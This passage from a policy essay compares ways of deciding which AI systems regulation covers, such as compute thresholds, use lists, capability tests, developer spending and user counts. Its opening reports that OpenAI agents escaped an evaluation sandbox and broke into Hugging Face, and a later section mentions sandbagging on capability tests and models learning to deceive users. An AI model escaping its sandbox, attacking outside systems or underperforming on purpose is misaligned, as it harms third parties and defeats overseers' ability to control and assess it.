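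It is also unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI, since they may have used every means available to solve the task without trying to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the law arguably did not require a report, though they allow that it might have.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is more definite, saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This seems too strong, because the exclusion depends on which behaviour the evaluation was meant to produce, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack a real company.

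None of these explanations depends on the compute threshold. The threshold could also have kept the law from covering the break-in, because the fourth category applies only to frontier models, and neither Arnold and Llerena nor KQED gives the training compute of the models involved. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model. Outside analysts had already estimated in 2025 that recent OpenAI models exceeded 10^26 operations, so these two probably did too. The definition of an incident is therefore the best-supported reason that the law didn't cover the break-in, and lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have changed that definition.

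California's response fits this explanation. A press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists recommendations from the state's November 2026 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. They include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power for the state to order a shutdown in an emergency. The list does not include a new compute threshold, but it does include baseline standards for "all AI companies", which could cover developers below the current threshold if legislators take the phrase literally.

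The break-in still had legal consequences. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report it under the EU's rules, though similar incidents in future may not qualify. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, arguing that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

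The incident is good evidence that the law should require a report even when no severe harm has occurred, but only weak evidence against using compute to select models. The compute threshold may have selected these models correctly before the next part of the law failed.

### Should the threshold be 10^25?

Anthropic's proposed federal bill would cover large developers' models trained with at least 10^25 operations. That would include models like the Claude models McCandlish described, assuming they used more than a tenth of California's threshold. If efficiency triples each year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about 2.1 years of progress, so a legislature that set the threshold at 10^25 in 2027 would face the same problem again in 2029.

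Sacks argues that such a low threshold would impose costs on smaller companies and independent developers that larger companies could absorb more easily. According to EconoTimes, he fears that safety rules would give the best-funded laboratories a competitive advantage. He has also argued that smaller, more focused models put pressure on those laboratories by offering useful performance at lower prices.

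His concern would be convincing if the bill covered everyone who trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, because training at that scale keeps getting cheaper. But a rule limited to large developers would spare most start-ups, unless it defined "large" very broadly. Such a rule would miss a new company with rich investors and no sales that trained a very capable model before it counted as large.

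Each side has something to gain. Anthropic already tests its models and publishes the results, so the rules would add less to its costs than to those of a rival that does neither. McCandlish's statement also supports his own company's bill. But the lower threshold would impose legal duties on Anthropic's own models that might not otherwise apply, and a company that only wanted to burden its competitors might not choose that. Sacks is a venture capitalist as well as a former official, and investors in start-ups generally benefit from lighter rules.

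OpenAI's position has changed in a similar way. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation and to strengthen their cybersecurity. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an expert who thought these requirements could also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors may struggle to pay for the safeguards. OpenAI itself said that its new controls had caused great cost and delay. Ball, who had criticised compute thresholds from outside the large companies, was working at OpenAI by November 2026, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

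These interests are a reason to check each side's claims rather than dismiss them. Developers could settle much of the argument by publishing the training compute and test results of their leading models. If models trained with 10^25 to 10^26 operations regularly match the best ones above 10^26, Anthropic has a strong case for lowering the threshold. If only one company's models do, lowering it would mostly bring in older and weaker models, at considerable cost to the regulator.

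### The lower threshold for biological models

Biden's 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, an early acknowledgement that specialised models can be dangerous at a small scale. At least two well-known models have since exceeded that threshold. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train. Evo 2, a DNA model that the non-profit Arc Institute released in February 2025, after Trump had revoked the order, took about 2 × 10^24.

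Evo 2's developers tried to reduce its potential for misuse by leaving viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. In their own evaluation, the model then performed poorly on such viruses. This does not show that every use of the model is safe, but it suggests that the choice of data affected the risk. The compute total does not reflect that choice, because training with those viruses included could have taken the same number of operations.

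The biological threshold therefore worked better as a reason to ask questions than as a measure of danger. Present laws don't require anyone to ask those questions. Evo 2's training compute was about a fifth of 10^25, so both Anthropic's proposal and a tenfold cut in the American threshold would still exclude it. A government worried about such models would need a separate threshold, as in Biden's order, or a rule based on the kind of training data.

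### What a lower threshold could fix

Missing efficient frontier models is a different problem from missing discrimination, although critics sometimes treat the two as the same objection. A general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations may have the same hacking skills as one trained with 2 × 10^26. A legislature can bring the smaller model under the law by lowering the threshold to 10^25. This will cause more false alarms, since the rules will also cover many less capable models, but the regulator will find some of the dangerous ones it was missing.

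No practical reduction in the compute threshold would cover Rotterdam's welfare model. Even a threshold low enough to cover it would not help a regulator decide which of the newly covered systems to examine, because training compute has almost no bearing on which ones are unfair. A regulator has to find the unfair systems by checking whom each one selects and whom it misclassifies.

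## Other ways to decide which systems to regulate

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate advanced AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), advised governments to choose a trigger for regulation that matches their aim. A government that wants to spare start-ups can exempt firms with few staff or little revenue. One that fears misuse of a particular skill can test models for that skill, and one that fears large-scale disruption can count users. The report advised using training compute at most as a first filter before other tests.

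When the California Department of Technology advises legislators on SB 53's definitions, it must favour those that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know early whether the law applies. A definition could meet all three criteria and still miss the systems that cause the harm in question, so whether it covers those systems matters at least as much.

### What a system is for

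A use-based rule applies when someone uses a system for a listed purpose, such as hiring or policing. The developer or user usually decides whether the system is covered, and a regulator may check later. This works well for a system built to do one job. The city of Rotterdam, for example, knew what its welfare model was for before anyone trained it.

Outsiders may struggle to check a company's decision about whether a rule covers it. Bommasani and colleagues warn against leaving that decision to companies, citing New York City's hiring law, under which very few employers published audits.

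General-purpose models are the bigger difficulty, because neither developers nor legislators can list all their uses in advance. Some dangers also don't depend on use. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a model may learn during training to deceive people, and that its users may have no way to notice. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, which isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses. A government can add uses to a list, but usually only after someone has noticed the problem.

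Use-based rules can also cover too much. Texas legislators considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required impact assessments for AI with a material effect on people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Their example is a small business, which they say the bill would have exempted, but a larger employer could have faced the same requirement. Legislators could avoid much of this problem by defining "decision" more narrowly.

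### What a model can do

Capability tests measure danger more directly than compute does. Testers might ask a model to find flaws in software, for example, and the law would apply if the model did well enough. The developer, a government institute or an outside auditor could run the test.

Such a test can only be run on a trained model, so the developer can't know before training whether the law will apply. It is also hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. Suppose a model fails at a task in all 100 attempts. Its true success rate could still be 3%, since a model with that rate would fail every time in about 5% of such tests (0.97^100). Someone who made 1,000 attempts would succeed about 30 times. Heim and Koessler add that small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change the results, so a model may fail only because the testers worded the question poorly.

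Developers can game the tests by choosing easy ones or by training a model to do badly on them. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings new legal duties. Compulsory independent testing, which the Governor of California proposed in November 2026, would remove much of that incentive, but the state would then need another way to decide who must be tested.

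Experts disagree about whether capabilities or compute are easier for outsiders to verify. Bommasani and colleagues say that outsiders can repeat a capability test, but may have to monitor the developer's computers to check a compute figure. Heim and Koessler consider capabilities much harder to verify than compute. An outsider with access to the model can repeat a published test in an afternoon, but needs a lot of skill to judge whether it was the right test. Checking compute takes little skill once the developer or its cloud company hands over the records.

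### Parameters and effective compute

A regulator could instead count a model's parameters, which is easier than estimating its training compute. Heim and Koessler prefer compute because it also reflects the amount of training data. Training a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 8.4 × 10^23 operations on 2 trillion tokens, but 6.3 × 10^24 on 15 trillion. The model trained on more data would probably be much more capable, even though both have the same number of parameters.

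Parameter counts are also easier to manipulate. A developer can prune a finished model, removing many of its parameters, without necessarily making it less capable. A model that uses only part of its network for each token can also have a huge number of parameters without a matching gain in ability.

Another measure, called effective compute, tries to correct for better training methods:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain over a reference method

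If a developer uses 5 × 10^25 operations and a method four times as efficient as the reference method, the model's effective compute is 2 × 10^26, so a threshold of 10^26 would cover it. In principle, a threshold on effective compute would therefore cover efficient frontier models that fall below the American threshold.

The efficiency gain is hard to measure. A new method may be four times as efficient at predicting text but only twice as efficient at programming, so regulators would have to choose a standard set of tasks. Developers could then game those tasks, as they could any capability test. They would also have to reveal how far their methods had advanced, which is information their rivals would want. Heim and Koessler think effective compute is promising but advise regulators not to use it yet.

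### Who the developer is

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the largest AI developers as companies, regardless of the training compute of their individual models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop AI at the frontier.

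Some proponents of regulating AI developers, rather than individual models, compare them to banks. Regulators approve medicines one at a time because a pill doesn't normally become riskier after it leaves the factory. They supervise a bank as a whole because its products can suddenly become dangerous if its internal controls fail. AI developers constantly change their products, and some of the danger comes from how they guard secrets, vet employees and use unreleased models. Dozens of small models working together may also be as dangerous as one large model, even if each took little compute to train.

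This approach would close a gap in SB 53, which requires transparency reports only for new or substantially modified models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, a large developer might have to report at regular intervals on any major new capability it found in any of its models, so nobody would have to decide whether an update was substantial enough to need a report.

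A company knows its budget early, and auditors can check its accounts. But the sample definition covers research on models with reasoning abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a company that also sells advertising and cloud services would have to decide which of its research fits. It might also divide the spending among several subsidiaries to avoid the rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that such tricks would be obvious.

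Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic measures of company size. Anthropic and OpenAI have few employees for their influence, and the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small developer can make very capable models. A headcount rule might miss such companies and cover a carmaker that was only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule avoids the second problem because it counts only spending on general-purpose AI, but it could still miss a small developer.

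A spending rule could work badly if dangerous abilities became cheap to develop. Legislators conceded in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require new legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they "do not have any very good answer" for such models. Their proposal also leaves face recognition and other narrow systems to other rules, so it was not meant to help the people Rotterdam investigated.

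### How many people it affects

A law can also apply once a system has enough users. The EU's Digital Services Act does this for online platforms. Annex XIII to the EU AI Act does something similar for general-purpose models. Its criteria include whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users and how many registered end users it has.

The number of users matters because a fault in a widely used model can affect many people at once. But a developer can't know that number before release, and the model may cause harm before then if it is stolen or a test goes wrong. One of the models in the Hugging Face break-in had not been released. Developers of open models may never know how many people use them, since anyone can download a copy and pass it on.

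The people a system harms are often not its users. Rotterdam's model had one user, the city, which used it to score about 30,000 people. For such systems, the number of people assessed would be a better measure than the number of users. European data-protection law already requires an impact assessment for some processing of personal data "on a large scale", and Heim and Koessler report that most of the thresholds set by member states depend on the number of people whose data is involved.

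A threshold of 10,000 people assessed would have covered Rotterdam's model. The city could have worked out the number before training, and an outsider could have checked it against public welfare figures. The number wouldn't show whether the model was fair, and the threshold would miss a biased system in a small town. Still, for this kind of harm, the number of people assessed does better than compute on all four tests.

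### Thresholds that move

Cohere, drawing on Hooker's essay, suggests replacing fixed compute thresholds with "dynamic" ones. A regulator can revise the threshold from time to time, or the law can set it by a formula, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far.

A formula saves officials the work of choosing a new number, but a developer can't apply it without knowing how much compute its rivals have used. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run so far, and that run used 4 × 10^26 operations. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^25 is above the threshold of 4 × 10^25. If a rival then completes a run of 10^27, the threshold rises to 10^26 and the developer's model is no longer covered, although the model hasn't changed. The developer may not find out if the rival keeps its figure secret.

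Officials can avoid this uncertainty by revising the threshold themselves and announcing the change in advance, but they have to revise it for good reasons. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission must take account of both better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler point out that only better algorithms make a model trained with 10^25 operations more capable, while better hardware just makes it cheaper to train.

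According to the California Assembly, legislators replaced the attorney general's power to adjust SB 53's scope with yearly recommendations from a state department. This method is slower because any change to the definitions now needs a new law. Bommasani and colleagues recommend making it possible to replace training compute as the measure, as well as to change the threshold. The department could in principle propose such a replacement, since the statute lets it advise on "whether and how" to update the definitions.

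### Combined triggers

Most of the laws already combine measures, as SB 53 does with compute and revenue. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, combines more. It lists six measures of a developer's scale, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than 500 AI staff and training compute above 10^26 operations, and adds a requirement about what the developer's systems can do.

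It matters a great deal whether a system must meet every condition or only one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a compute threshold flags 90% of dangerous models and 2% of harmless ones, that a capability test flags 80% and 5%, and that their errors are unrelated.

| Rule | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 72% | 0.1% |
| Either condition | 98% | 6.9% |

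The "either" rule misses far fewer dangerous models, but it requires a capability test for every model below the compute threshold, which removes the main advantage of using compute as a cheap first filter. The "both" rule requires tests only for models above the threshold, but it misses every dangerous model below it. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to find the most capable models, and with user numbers to find the most widely used.

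A government could also combine several measures into an index, so that a high score on one makes up for a low score on another. It would then have to decide how many users should count as much as 10^25 training operations, and no research answers that question. Annex XIII instead lets the Commission weigh its criteria case by case. This flexibility could help catch some systems that the compute threshold misses, but developers can't easily predict the result.

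### Five systems compared

The table applies the main triggers to five systems:

- Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model.
- A police face-recognition service like Clearview's.
- A biological model like Evo 2, trained with about 2 × 10^24 operations.
- A frontier model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.
- A start-up's version of Llama 3.1 405B, fine-tuned with 10^22 operations to find flaws in software.

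The capability test is whether a system can give serious help with biological weapons or hacking. The moving threshold is a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. In the table, that run is assumed to be 10^27 operations, which is Sacks's rough figure for leading models.

| Trigger | Welfare model | Face recognition | Biological model | Frontier model | Start-up's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
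| Compute above 10^25 | No | No | No | Yes | Only if Meta's training counts |
| Compute above 10^26 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Use on the EU's high-risk list | Yes | Yes | No | Only in some products | No |
| Capability test | No | No | Perhaps | Probably | Perhaps |
| Developer spends over $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI | No | No | No | Probably | No |
| Over 10,000 business users | No | Probably not | Probably not | Probably, after release | Perhaps later |
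| Over 10,000 people assessed | Yes | Yes | No | Only in some products | No |
| Moving compute threshold | No | No | No | No | No |
| Compute above 10^25 or capability test | No | No | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps |

The moving threshold covers none of the five. Critics propose moving thresholds because fixed ones become outdated, but one that follows the largest training runs would currently be about as high as California's and would miss the same efficient frontier models. A threshold that fell as training methods improved would cover more of these models, but also more small companies.

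The spending rule might miss the frontier model too. At the price Heim and Koessler used in 2024, about $7 million for 10^25 operations, the final training run would cost roughly $35 million. Staff and experiments would add a lot, but a frugal company could perhaps build the model for well under $1 billion a year. The rule would miss Clearview, because the 2025 settlement valued 23% of the company at about $52 million, which makes the whole company worth about $225 million.

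A generic revenue test could cover Rotterdam's welfare model because Accenture, which has revenue in the tens of billions of dollars, helped to build it. The same test could exempt an identical model built by the city's own staff, because the city isn't a company.

The use-based rule doesn't cover the biological model because biological research isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and someone planning an attack would be unlikely to declare that purpose. A capability test is more promising, but it might also leave the model unregulated, since Evo 2 did badly on the kinds of virus left out of its training data. Another user might restore the ability with further training, so a regulator would need to test both what the model can do now and what it could easily be trained to do.

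Whether the start-up's model exceeds the EU threshold depends on whose compute is counted. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the original, which is above the threshold. The start-up added less than a thousandth of that, and the EU would hold it responsible for a new model only if it had added one-third. California's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* had a different rule for fine-tuned models, which included a minimum cost of $10 million, while the start-up's fine-tuning would cost about $7,000 at the 2024 price.

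No single trigger covers all five systems. A list of uses would cover the first two. A capability test could cover the other three, but only if a regulator knew which models to test. The regulator could use compute or spending to find the frontier model's developer, but not to find a model trained for $7,000. It could look for such models on Hugging Face and other platforms where developers share them, but would still miss any that a company sold privately.
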